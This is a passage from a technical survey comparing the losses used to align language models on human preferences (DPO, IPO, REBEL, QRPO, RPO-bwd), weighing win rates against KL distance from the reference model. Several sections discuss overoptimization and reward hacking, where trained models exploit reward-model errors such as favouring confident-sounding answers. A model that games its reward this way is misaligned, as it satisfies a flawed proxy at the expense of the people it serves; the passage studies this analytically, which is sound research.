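On average, wins exceeded losses by 6.6 percentage points for IPO and 3.4 for DPO. Each difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so several rows are compatible with no effect. IPO's largest gain came with the 6.9B model on Reddit summaries, the same model and task for which Rafailov and colleagues had seen little or no decline. IPO evidently had room to improve even without a decline. Blending the weights at every step was less successful on this model and task, winning 39.2% of cases and losing 48.2%.

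Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that a fixed reference causes trouble because the curvature of DPO's loss vanishes as the gap widens. If the probabilities of both answers have begun to fall by then, the fall may be hard to reverse with further training. They suggest that something similar could happen with IPO. The explanation fits IPO less well, however, because the curvature of a squared loss with respect to the gap is constant. In a repetition of the tree-shaped toy problem with many random seeds, training with either loss still moved probability to sequences outside the data.

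Adjusting the KL penalty can also improve the trade-off. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested ε-DPO, a variant that does this, on Anthropic's dialogues at β = 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. ε-DPO's best result was better than DPO's, and it used KL distance more efficiently than DPO with a changing reference.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, a broader comparison from 2025, found that the important distinction was whether a method compares two answers or scores each one separately, rather than which loss function it uses. DPO and IPO both compare two answers, which is a reason to expect only a modest difference between them.

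## Comparing the losses at equal distance from the reference model

The fourth premise is that models trained with a squared loss give better answers than models trained with a logistic loss at the same KL distance, or at least when a developer tunes both. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang and colleagues tested this by training models with six losses and grading their answers with a gold preference model. The models reached similar peak win rates at similar KL distances, and the losses differed mainly in the coefficient needed to reach them. In a later study, the source of the training answers made a clearer difference than the choice of loss.

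### Six losses and a gold preference model

Tang and colleagues used Stiennon and colleagues' dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, the gold model, to predict which of two summaries people prefer, and relabeled the dataset with it. They also used it to evaluate the results, so the labels and the evaluation followed the same standard. The opponent in every comparison was a strong model that they had trained online against the gold model.

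For each loss they tried a range of β and two learning rates. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with an evaluation on 256 prompts every 2,000 steps. If the batch size was 32, as in their related experiments, each run made about seven passes through the data, compared with one in the Pythia study. The paper gives the size of the trained models as 110 million parameters in one place and 700 million in another.

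The six losses were the logistic, squared and hinge losses and three from older work on classification. In the table, z is β × the log-ratio gap, and the third column gives the strength of regularization at the start of training, relative to the squared loss at the same β.

| Loss | f(z) | Strength at the start | Effect once z exceeds 1 | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 1 | narrows the gap | about 1 |
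| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − z)² | 1 | none | about 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | not defined | none | about 10 |
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 1/2 | widens the gap | 1 to 10 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 1 | widens the gap | about 10 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | 1/2 | widens the gap | about 10 |

The last column is approximate. The paper reports that the four non-squared losses "mostly" peaked near 10, and elsewhere that the logistic loss did best overall near 1. It also describes all six losses as convex, but the Savage loss is not convex because it levels off for badly misranked pairs.

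### One curve for all six losses

Tang and colleagues plotted the gold win rate of every checkpoint against its KL distance. Under each loss, the win rate rose and then fell. The six curves looked much alike, with peaks of similar height at similar distances.

Runs with different β covered different stretches of the same curve. With the logistic loss, a β of 100 kept the model close to its starting point, while a β of 0.01 took it far past the peak. For values of β in between, how far a model moved along the curve also depended on the number of training steps. A developer could therefore reach much the same win rate by changing β or by stopping at a different time.

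This is good evidence against a large advantage for the squared loss, but it can't exclude a small one. With 256 prompts, each win rate is as uncertain as in the Pythia study, and the comparison depends on how far many scattered points overlap. The exponential loss peaked slightly higher than the others, which Tang and colleagues thought might be due to chance. They also tested only one task.

A separate evaluation used models trained on the original human labels. PaLM 2, a Google language model, compared 2,000 summaries with those of the supervised model. Nearly all the losses did best at a β between 0.1 and 1, with similar peaks, and their win rates dropped more sharply when β became too large. In direct comparisons, the models trained at β = 0.1 were about evenly matched. This last result is weaker evidence about the fourth premise than the gold-model curves are, because the losses behave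 alike when β is small.

### How β changes the comparison

At large β, the squared and truncated squared losses kept the KL distance smaller than the logistic loss did. The hinge loss gave the next smallest distance, and the exponential and Savage losses gave distances similar to the logistic loss's.

The strength of regularization at the start doesn't explain this ordering. The exponential loss starts with the same strength as the squared loss, yet it behaved like the logistic loss. The exponential and logistic losses both keep widening the gap. The truncated squared loss stops widening the gap at the target but doesn't shrink a gap that overshoots it. It gave nearly the same results as the full squared loss, which suggests that the penalty for overshooting contributes little in practice.

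At small β, where a finite target was supposed to help most, the difference nearly disappeared. One can see why by writing out two of the losses for z close to zero:

squared: (z − 1)² = 1 − 2z + z²

logistic: log(1 + e^(−z)) ≈ 0.69 − z/2 + z²/8

When β is small, z stays close to zero even after the gap has grown considerably, so the z² terms hardly matter. Both losses then push the gap wider with nearly constant strength. That strength differs between the two losses, but common optimizers rescale their steps, which removes most of the difference. At β = 0.01 and a gap of 10, IPO's push is 10% weaker than at the start and DPO's is 5% weaker. IPO still has a finite target, a gap of 100, but training may end long before reaching it.

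### Reconciling equal β with equal KL distance

In the Pythia study, performance declines less with IPO than with the other losses at equal β. All the losses could still follow the same curve of performance against distance from the reference model, if IPO moves away from that model more slowly.

Imagine that a model's win rate starts at 40%, peaks at 55% at a KL distance of 10, and is back to 40% at a distance of 40, whichever loss the developer uses. Suppose also that at any given coefficient, DPO takes the model four times as far as IPO. The results might look like this:

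| Coefficient | DPO: KL distance, win rate | IPO: KL distance, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5, 51% | 0.6, 47% |
| 0.1 | 10, 55% | 2.5, 51% |
| 0.01 | 40, 40% | 10, 55% |

The two methods have the same win rate at every KL distance and the same best result, yet DPO is about 4 points ahead in the first two rows and IPO is 15 points ahead in the last. Someone who ran only the last row's coefficient would conclude that IPO is better and prevents overoptimization. A sweep will make IPO look better if it includes many small coefficients, and DPO if it includes many large ones.

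Real runs follow this pattern less closely. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the difference in KL distance nearly vanished at small β, but in the Pythia study IPO stayed closer to the reference at the same β. A target only matters once training brings the gaps near it, so what counts as a small β depends on the model, the learning rate and the length of the run. The two studies differed in all three, which may explain the disagreement, though nobody seems to have checked.

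The win rates of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, which hardly fell under IPO, also remain partly unexplained. A single curve would account for them if training stopped before or near the peak, but IPO may instead preserve quality better in larger models. Comparing IPO and DPO checkpoints at KL distances where DPO had clearly begun to decline would help distinguish these explanations. The gold-model study cannot distinguish them because its trained models had at most 700 million parameters.

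### Matching models in newer studies

Comparing models at equal KL distance requires measuring the distance, since neither β nor the training loss is a reliable substitute. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at four values of β. The KL distance per token was 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, as expected if a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. But at β = 0.0005 the model hardly moved.

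The reason is that β also affects the speed of training. DPO's initial push on the gap is β/2, so a very small β makes every step tiny. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that training effectively stops once the push falls below some tolerance t, at a gap of

log(β/t − 1) / β

This gap is largest when β is about 4.6t. When β is below 2t, training never starts. IPO has the opposite problem. In its usual form, its initial gradient is proportional to 1/β, so a smaller β makes the first steps larger. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, compensates for the effect in DPO at ordinary values of β, from about 0.01 to 0.2. With plain gradient descent, DPO and IPO would train at very different speeds when compared at equal β.

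Matching runs by their loss is no better. Kruzhilov found two DPO runs on UltraFeedback, with different combinations of β and learning rate, whose validation losses were nearly identical throughout training. Yet their KL distances differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for answer length, differed by about 14 percentage points.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, a more recent comparison, does measure KL distance. It covers eight methods, including DPO and IPO, with at least six coefficients for each and several learning rates for most. In its plot of the best benchmark scores against KL distance for Llama 3.1 8B, the confidence intervals of DPO, IPO and the other methods that compare two answers overlap. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the best DPO run won 91.2% of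 500 comparisons and the best IPO run won 91.4%. These results, from newer and larger models, agree with the gold-model study, although win rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show.

Other recent plots of quality against KL distance, such as the one in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, compare versions of DPO, so they do not test the squared loss.

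The *Blur* study also reports the coefficient that worked best for each method. It uses the form of IPO with a target gap of 1/(2β), so DPO should need a coefficient about four times as large as IPO's.

| Model and task | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO | Ratio | IPO's target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 500 |
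| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.003 | 0.001 | 3 | 500 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 0.005 | 0.001 | 5 | 500 |

IPO's best coefficient was lower in all four cases. The ratios vary around the predicted value, and one cannot expect much closer agreement when neighbouring values in a sweep differ by up to a factor of five.

The last column is more surprising, because a target gap of 500 is finite but very large. A chat run in this study lasted only about 480 steps, so most gaps probably never came near the target, and the short run, rather than the squared loss, kept the model close to the reference. In the T5 experiments, which ran for 20,000 steps, the best target gap was about 1. When a developer trains briefly, IPO may work best with a target so large that the squared loss barely limits how far the model moves from the reference.

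### What a more forgiving coefficient is worth

IPO appeals to a developer who cannot run a sweep because it lowers the risk of the worse of the two mistakes in setting the coefficient. A coefficient that is too small may leave the model worse than the reference, while one that is too large limits the improvement but keeps the model near a reference that already worked. In the invented example, moving one row up from DPO's best setting loses 4 points, and moving one row down loses 15.

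The same developer could get similar protection by using DPO with a β about four times as large. IPO would be less sensitive to the choice of β only if its win rate stayed near the peak over a wider range of values, but Tang and colleagues mostly saw the peak move to a lower β. IPO also provides little protection when β is very small, so it helps with a moderate error but not an extreme one.

### Online IPO against online DPO

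The results so far come from offline training, but the best evidence for the squared loss comes from online training. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online versions of IPO, DPO and SLiC on summaries of news articles.

At each step, the current model wrote two summaries, and a 3-billion-parameter preference model estimated the probability p that the first was better. The loss included a term for each summary as the winner, weighted by p for the first and 1 − p for the second. The trained models had 770 million parameters. For each method, the researchers tried five coefficients from 0.1 to 10, evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 30,000, and kept the best. They then repeated the best settings with three random seeds, and PaLM 2 compared summaries from every seed of one method with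 those from every seed of another on 2,000 articles.

They also introduced IPO-MD, which draws its answers from a blend of the current model and the reference model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the method in each row won, with the standard deviation over the nine pairings of seeds in brackets.

| | Online DPO | Online SLiC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8 (3.8) | 60.8 (2.5) | 79.1 (1.2) |
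| IPO-MD | 60.0 (2.8) | 59.4 (2.0) | 77.8 (0.4) |

Online IPO and IPO-MD were indistinguishable, with online IPO winning 51.5% of their direct comparisons. IPO-MD's best blend of the current policy and the reference model gave the reference a weight of only 12.5%, so the two methods trained on similar answers.

A lead of about 10 points over DPO is much larger than anything in the tuned offline comparisons above. There are two reasons to expect the squared loss to do better here. With answers from the current model, the squared penalty acts as a true KL penalty. The two online methods also pursue different goals. Calandriello and colleagues prove that online IPO settles where

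π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(P(y preferred to the model's own answers) / τ) / Z

Online IPO converges to a Nash equilibrium of a game between two copies of the model. Each copy is rewarded for writing the preferred answer and penalised for moving away from the reference model, and neither can improve its score by changing its behaviour alone. Online DPO generally converges to a different policy. When there are only two possible answers, the two methods agree only if people are evenly split between those answers.

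The experiment compares each method's best checkpoint, so it does not show that online IPO is better at equal KL distance. It also uses only one task and one judge. SLiC's best coefficient was 10, the top of the range, so a wider search might have improved it. DPO's best was 5, inside the range, and IPO's was 1. The ratio of DPO's coefficient to IPO's is again close to the predicted factor of four.

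The sweep also shows a drawback of IPO's stronger regularization. At small coefficients, online IPO and DPO had similar win rates, as in the offline experiments. At larger coefficients, IPO's win rate fell much faster than DPO's.

### The gap between online and offline training

Calandriello and colleagues found that the online versions of both DPO and IPO did significantly better than the offline versions. They add that their setting strongly favours online training, because the starting model could already write good summaries. Tang and colleagues examined this difference in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using the IPO loss throughout so that only the source of the answers changed.

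The experiments used four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs for each task. Offline training used those pairs directly. Online training first fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to them, then used it to label fresh answers, so neither approach received additional human or gold labels.

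Both approaches overoptimized. At the same KL distance, online training generally had the higher win rate, and its peak win rate was higher on all four tasks. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Offline training was swept over learning rates, coefficients and run lengths, while online training used a single setting, so tuning online training more would probably have widened the gap.

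Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations:

- **Coverage.** They saved all the answers from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. This helped little except on Chatbot Arena. Without the shuffling, offline training would have reproduced the online run exactly, so the order of the data matters as well as its content. A small amount of shuffling did no harm.
- **Quality.** They trained offline on pairs in which the final online model had written both answers. The trained model improved only slightly on the supervised model, although its training answers were much better than its own.
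- **Accuracy.** Models trained offline ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while those trained online ranked about half or fewer correctly. The online models nevertheless wrote better answers.
- **The contrast between two answers.** They replaced IPO with plain supervised training on the better answer of each pair. A gap between online and offline training remained on most tasks.
- **Model size.** With trained models of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap narrowed, but slowly.

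Having the supervised model write at least one answer in each pair helped offline training more consistently than any other change. Such pairs resemble those used in the first steps of an online run. A larger difference in quality between the two answers did not help by itself.

In theory, the source of the answers also affects IPO even with unlimited data, because the formula for IPO's optimum in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* includes the distribution of training answers. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time and prefer either of them to a poor answer C 99% of the time. If half the training answers are A and half are B, the optimal gap between A and B at τ = 0.1 is 3, or about 20 to one, as in the earlier two-answer example. If 90% of the training answers are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, the gap is only 0.3, or about 1.3 to one. People now prefer both A and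 B to a typical training answer nearly every time, so IPO's optimum barely separates them.

In two studies by Tang and colleagues, changing the data source while keeping the loss fixed separated the curves of win rate against KL distance, whereas six losses produced nearly the same curve when the source was fixed. An exact ratio between the two effects can't be calculated because the studies used different tasks and settings and report the online-offline gap mainly as curves.

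*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) makes a similar comparison using accuracy on school mathematics problems. The researchers trained 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five random seeds each, and none was significantly better than the original. They estimate that the choice of loss changes accuracy by about 1 percentage point, the broader type of training by about 10, and model size by about 50. The significance test was strict, because with five seeds a variant had to lead by nearly three times the usual variation between seeds. The 1-point estimate is therefore more informative than the lack of significant results, but it measures accuracy after training rather than quality at a given KL distance.

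## Regression on reward differences: REBEL and its successors

Unlike IPO, REBEL takes each pair's target gap from reward-model scores, and it usually trains on answers the current model generates. Switching from ordinary DPO to REBEL changes the loss, the label and the data at once. Since the source of the data alone can change win rates considerably, REBEL's advantage over DPO is evidence for the squared loss only if one can separate the effects of the three changes.

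### Separating the changes on Reddit summaries

In the REBEL paper, Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. Their offline DPO used pairs labelled by people. They also ran an iterative version of DPO, which helps to separate the differences between offline DPO and REBEL. Like REBEL, iterative DPO has the current model write two summaries of each post, scores both with a reward model and measures the gap from the latest model. But it keeps only which summary scored higher, and applies the logistic loss.

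GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 600 randomly chosen test posts. The table gives averages over three seeds, with the standard deviation of the win rate in brackets.

| Model size and method | Win rate, % | Reward score | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, offline DPO | 42.7 (1.8) | 0.10 | 29.6 |
| 1.4B, iterative DPO | 47.2 (1.3) | 1.73 | 29.7 |
| 1.4B, PPO | 51.7 (1.4) | 1.74 | 29.3 |
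| 1.4B, REBEL | 55.1 (1.4) | 1.84 | 32.6 |
| 2.8B, offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| 2.8B, iterative DPO | 63.1 (1.4) | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| 2.8B, PPO | 67.4 (1.3) | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| 2.8B, REBEL | 70.2 (1.3) | 2.44 | 29.0 |

At 2.8 billion parameters, offline DPO matched the other methods' reward score, but its summaries had a win rate 9 to 17 points lower and its KL distance from the reference policy was more than twice as large. The reward score is a proxy for summary quality, so these results are consistent with overoptimization.

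Switching from offline to iterative DPO removed the extra KL distance and raised the win rate by 9.4 points. Switching from iterative DPO to REBEL raised the win rate by another 7.1 points but did not reduce the KL distance. Most of the reduction in KL distance therefore came with the move to online training, not with the squared loss.

This pattern doesn't hold for the 1.4B models. Offline DPO ended at the same KL distance from the reference as iterative DPO, but its summaries had a much lower reward score. REBEL again had the highest win rate, 7.9 points above iterative DPO, but this time its KL distance was about 3 higher.

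REBEL's lead over iterative DPO is more than five standard deviations at both sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two methods differ in both loss and label, so this comparison alone can't show which matters more. PPO also uses the size of the reward but doesn't regress on reward differences, and its lead over iterative DPO is more than half of REBEL's at each size. Much of REBEL's improvement may therefore come from training on how much better one summary is than another, although PPO differs from iterative DPO in other ways too.

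Besides changing the source of the answers, the move from offline to iterative DPO replaced the human labellers with a reward model and updated the reference policy every round. The online methods also received a fixed low reward for any summary longer than 53 tokens. Offline DPO had no such signal, so summaries cut off at the limit could explain part of its low win rate.

The printed formula for the iterative DPO baseline puts the sign of the preference outside the logarithm. When the second summary is better, that loss has no lower bound, and its gradient with respect to the gap grows instead of shrinking. This is probably a misprint, because the text describes ordinary DPO. But if the code followed the formula, the comparison would be unfair to the logistic loss.

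At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL won 78.1% of comparisons and offline DPO won 68.4%. Gao and colleagues did not report iterative DPO at this size, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from REBEL's objective and how much from collecting new data during training. They took the scores for PPO (77.6%) and the best version of RLOO (77.9%), a simpler reinforcement learning method, from other papers. REBEL's advantage over these is mainly practical, since at 2.8 billion parameters it ran faster than both and needed less memory.

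### The KL penalty inside the reward

The squared loss was not the only thing that kept REBEL near the original model. Gao and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from each summary's reward:

r(y) = reward model score − γ × log[π_t(y)/π_0(y)]

Here π_t is the current model, π_0 is the original one and γ was 0.05. Without the penalty, REBEL's total gap could keep growing round after round. With it, if each regression were exact, the total gap G between two summaries would change as follows, where D is the difference in their reward model scores:

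new G = old G + η × (D − γ × old G)

The gap stops changing when G = D/γ, which is 20 times the difference in scores. The optimum of classic RLHF with β = 0.05 has the same gap. At η = 1, each round closes 5% of the remaining distance, so the gap gets halfway to its final size in about 14 rounds. In this idealized case, η affects how quickly the gap reaches its final size but not what that size is.

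Iterative DPO used the same penalty coefficient. Its label depends on which summary has the higher reward after the penalty, so the label reverses once the gap exceeds D/γ. Both methods therefore stop widening a gap at the same point, although the logistic loss on its own has no finite target. That would explain their similar KL distances, but the experiment never tested an unrestrained logistic loss online.

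### Step size and distance

An appendix to the REBEL paper varies η for the 2.8B model on the same task.

| η | KL distance | Reward score | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.4 | 1.37 | 55.5 |
| 0.7 | 14.2 | 1.60 | 59.9 |
| 1.0 | 29.0 | 2.44 | 70.2 |
| 2.0 | 16.9 | 1.76 | 62.5 |

The value of η did not reliably control how far the model moved. The KL distance fell by 40% between η = 1 and η = 2, even though a larger η sets wider targets for each round, which one would expect to keep the distance growing or at least not reduce it. The regressions may have been less accurate when the targets were wider, but the paper does not test this.

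The win rates rise steadily when the runs are ordered by KL distance rather than by η. None of the four runs had clearly passed its peak, so the sweep does not show whether REBEL prevents a decline at larger distances. At η = 2, REBEL nearly matched iterative DPO's win rate (62.5% against 63.1%) at a smaller KL distance (16.9 against 28.1). This is the best evidence in the paper that REBEL gives higher quality at a given distance, but it compares REBEL with only one iterative DPO setting, and the two methods also differ in their labels.

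Another appendix plots reward against KL distance for REBEL and PPO during training. REBEL moved further from the reference and reached higher reward scores, but the two methods ended with similar values of both. The plotted reward is the score that both methods were trained to raise, so the plot cannot show overoptimization.

### The same pairs for DPO and REBEL

Gao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with Llama 3 8B Instruct. The starting model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them. The best and worst answers became a training pair. DPO and the first round of REBEL trained on identical pairs, so they differed only in the loss and the label. REBEL then trained for two more rounds, with new answers each time.

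The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without length correction, and scores on two other chat benchmarks. One of these, Arena-Hard, consists of difficult user prompts.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9 | 22.6 | 22.3 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 41.6 | 34.0 | 8.11 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 41.8 | 34.5 | 8.13 |
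| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 30.4 | 8.07 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 30.0 | 8.01 |

After one round, REBEL led DPO by 3.4 points on the corrected AlpacaEval score and by at most half a point on the other measures. Gao and colleagues attribute REBEL's lead to the extra detail in the reward differences. The table has no error bars, and a raw AlpacaEval win rate typically has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so only the corrected score suggests a real difference.

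Further rounds raised the AlpacaEval scores but lowered Arena-Hard from 34.5 to 30.0, with nearly all of the drop in round 2. The researchers suspected overfitting to the training data, though they did not test this, and suggested a larger, more varied dataset. Reward hacking could also produce this pattern if ArmoRM and AlpacaEval both reward some features that Arena-Hard does not.

These runs used no KL penalty in the reward and set η to 1,000,000 in round 1, then 10,000 and 100. This seems inconsistent with the paper's remark that η = 1 worked best in all its experiments. The values are so large partly because ArmoRM's scores vary much less than those of the summarization reward models, but even a score difference of 0.04 gives a target gap of 40,000 in the first round.

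### A tuned comparison with quantile rewards

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) made the most thorough comparison of REBEL and DPO in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*. They trained 225 models each with DPO, REBEL, SimPO and their own method, QRPO. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a logistic loss that averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens and uses no reference model.

QRPO is also a squared-loss method, but it sets a target for each answer separately. REBEL needs two answers because the unknown number Z cancels only when one compares them. QRPO instead replaces an answer's reward with its quantile q, the share of the reference model's own answers to that prompt that score no higher. If the rewards are continuous, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the reference model's answers, whatever the original scores looked like. Z is then the average of exp(q/β) over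 that range:

Z = β × (e^(1/β) − 1)

With Z known, the training target for the log-ratio of a single answer is approximately

(q − 1)/β + log(1/β)

This fixes one weakness of losses based on gaps. If two answers to a prompt both become much less likely, the gap between them can stay the same, but each answer moves away from its own QRPO target. No target exceeds log(1/β), so the KL distance at the exact optimum is also bounded. It is about log(1/β) − 1, which is 1.3 at β = 0.1 and 7.1 at β = 0.0003.

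Those limits assume that the model fits every possible answer, and a small β makes that unrealistic. At β = 0.1, QRPO raises the probability of answers in roughly the top 23% and has a target of −2.7 for a median answer. At β = 0.0003, it raises the probability of only the top quarter of one percent, and the target for a median answer is about −1,660. Nearly all training then consists of making answers less likely, and the loss does not control where the lost probability goes. Matrenok and colleagues saw this in their runs at small β, where models improved quickly and later deteriorated sharply. They got their best chat results in this range but warn against using it in large training pipelines, where damage to other tasks could go unnoticed.

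### Protocol and results

For the chat experiments, Matrenok and colleagues trained two fine-tuned models, Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, on UltraFeedback or on Magpie-Air, a dataset of about 98,000 pairs written by a stronger Llama model. They tried six data settings for each combination of model and dataset. Some used the dataset's answers and others used answers from the model about to be trained, with or without supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers first. In each setting, they ran every method with three learning rates and three values of β. REBEL ran for a single round against a fixed reference, so all four methods trained offline.

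ArmoRM scored fresh answers from five checkpoints per run. The researchers used half of the held-out prompts to select checkpoints and the other half to report results. The error bars include variation from resampling a trained model's answers but not from repeating the training.

They also trained the Llama model on 2,641 programming problems from LeetCode, a coding practice site. For each problem, the model wrote 20 solutions, which they grouped randomly into ten pairs. The reward was the share of test cases a solution passed. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for chat and the average share of tests passed for LeetCode, all in percent.

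| Model and data | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 39.5 | 47.0 | 49.8 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Llama, LeetCode | 30.2 | 26.1 | 22.3 | 32.7 |

REBEL did not clearly beat DPO in any row. On LeetCode, its test pass rate was 4 percentage points lower than DPO's. The task should have suited REBEL, because the number of tests passed contains information that a win or loss discards. The exact margin is uncertain because each half of the test set contained only about 110 problems. On the half used for selection, DPO led REBEL by 1.6 points and was level with QRPO.

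QRPO had the best or tied-best score in all five rows, but its more detailed rewards may not be the reason. On Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues compared each training answer with only one answer from the reference model, so the quantile could only be 0 or 1, which is a win-or-loss label. Setting a separate target for each answer may have helped more than knowing the size of the reward.

In the detailed results, which allow comparison within the same data setting, DPO's best model had a higher ArmoRM score than REBEL's in about three quarters of the 24 chat settings, even though REBEL trained on those scores directly. Three of REBEL's wins came in settings where DPO trained on GPT-4's labels, which put it at a disadvantage when scored by ArmoRM.

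The choice of data mattered more than the choice between REBEL and DPO. For Llama on Magpie-Air, REBEL's average score varied between 0.178 and 0.194 across data settings, while the best REBEL and DPO models differed by less than 0.001. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to data in models that process images. DPO was most stable in that study when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers.

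REBEL's best checkpoint also came before the end of the single pass through the data in 22 of the 24 settings, compared with 21 for DPO. Random variation between checkpoints could explain some of these cases, but if longer training had usually helped, the final checkpoint would have been the best more often. A squared loss with reward-based targets evidently did not remove the need to stop early.

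### Whether REBEL's targets bound anything

REBEL's best β (defined as 1/η) was 0.0001 or 0.000001 for chat, depending on the model, and 0.01 for the programming problems. The sweep also included 0.01 for chat, but it was not the best value in any of the 24 chat settings.

The next table shows what these values imply for two chat answers whose ArmoRM scores differ by 0.04, about as much as REBEL improved the Llama model's average score on Magpie-Air. It lists how strongly each loss pushes the gap wider, as a multiple of its push at the start of training. Negative numbers mean that the loss narrows the gap.

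| Current gap | DPO, β = 0.01 | REBEL, β = 0.01 (target 4) | REBEL, β = 0.0001 (target 400) | REBEL, β = 0.000001 (target 40,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.54 | −24 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.04 | −99 | 0 | 0.99 |

A target of 40,000 is finite but unreachable in practice. The study's longest training examples had 2,048 tokens, including the prompt. To reach the target by suppressing one answer of that length, the model would have to make each token about 300 million times less likely than the reference model does. While the model is far below such a target, REBEL's push toward it is nearly constant, as IPO's is at small β.

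At these settings, REBEL restrains the gap less than DPO does, because DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap grows. Even with a target gap of 400, REBEL increases the gap more strongly than DPO does until the gap is close to 400. The learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the model moves, much as in the tuned IPO runs with target gaps of 500.

On LeetCode, by contrast, two solutions whose pass rates differ by 0.5 have a target gap of 50 at β = 0.01. Training could plausibly reach that target, and LeetCode is one of the tasks on which REBEL trailed DPO.

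REBEL was also tuned more coarsely than DPO. Neighbouring values of β differed by a factor of 100 in its sweep and by about 3 in DPO's. Matrenok and colleagues took REBEL's values from the REBEL paper and gave every method the same number of settings, but a value between 0.01 and 0.0001 might have worked better. The results are therefore stronger evidence that REBEL has no automatic advantage than that it would be worse if tuned as finely as DPO.

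### Changing the loss while keeping the reward

Gao and colleagues left open whether a loss other than squared loss would work better for regression on rewards. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia addressed this question in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, using a framework that separates the information in the label from the shape of the loss.

| Information in the label | Logistic-type loss | Squared loss |
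|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better | DPO, cDPO | IPO |
| How much better it is | RPO-bwd | REBEL (one round) |

RPO-bwd compares two numbers for each pair. One is a, the model's implicit reward difference, and the other is b, the reward model's difference multiplied by a scale factor. It converts both into probabilities with the logistic function and minimizes the KL divergence between them. The push towards a wider gap is

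σ(b) − σ(a)

The push is zero when a equals b, so RPO-bwd has the same finite target as a squared loss on the same rewards, and comparing the two changes only the loss. The push of RPO-bwd never exceeds 1, whereas the push of a squared loss grows with the distance from the target. DPO is the limiting case of RPO-bwd in which b is infinite.

For that test, Sun and colleagues used a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the standard for good answers. It labelled answers to 120,000 user prompts and scored the trained models. At both 8 and 70 billion parameters, DPO, RPO-bwd and SimPO performed better than a squared loss and KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad.

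Sun and colleagues compared online RPO-bwd with RLOO, which raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to how its reward compares with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. They proved that RLOO with a KL penalty has the same gradient, up to a constant, as a squared loss on fresh answers. RPO-bwd outperformed RLOO. They note that RPO-bwd's conversion to probabilities also normalizes the rewards, which may be part of its advantage.

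These experiments measure how well each loss raises a reward that is correct by definition. They are evidence against the squared loss as an optimizer, but they do not test which loss leads to less reward hacking when the reward model is wrong.

### When the reward model is wrong

The equivalence between squared-loss regression and RLOO is a reason to doubt that the regression's finite target reduces overoptimization. With two fresh answers per prompt, one step of this regression against a fixed reference is a step of ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The finite target is the optimum of classic RLHF, expressed as a difference between two answers. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the KL penalty did not raise the true quality attainable at a given KL distance.

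REBEL's targets also contain the reward model's errors. Suppose people consider two answers equally good, but the reward model scores one of them one point higher because it sounds more confident. With β = 0.05, the target gap is 20, and a policy that fit it perfectly would raise the odds of the confident answer over the other by a factor of about 485 million relative to the reference policy. IPO and DPO can learn a similar bias from labels, but in REBEL a larger scoring error directly produces a larger target gap.

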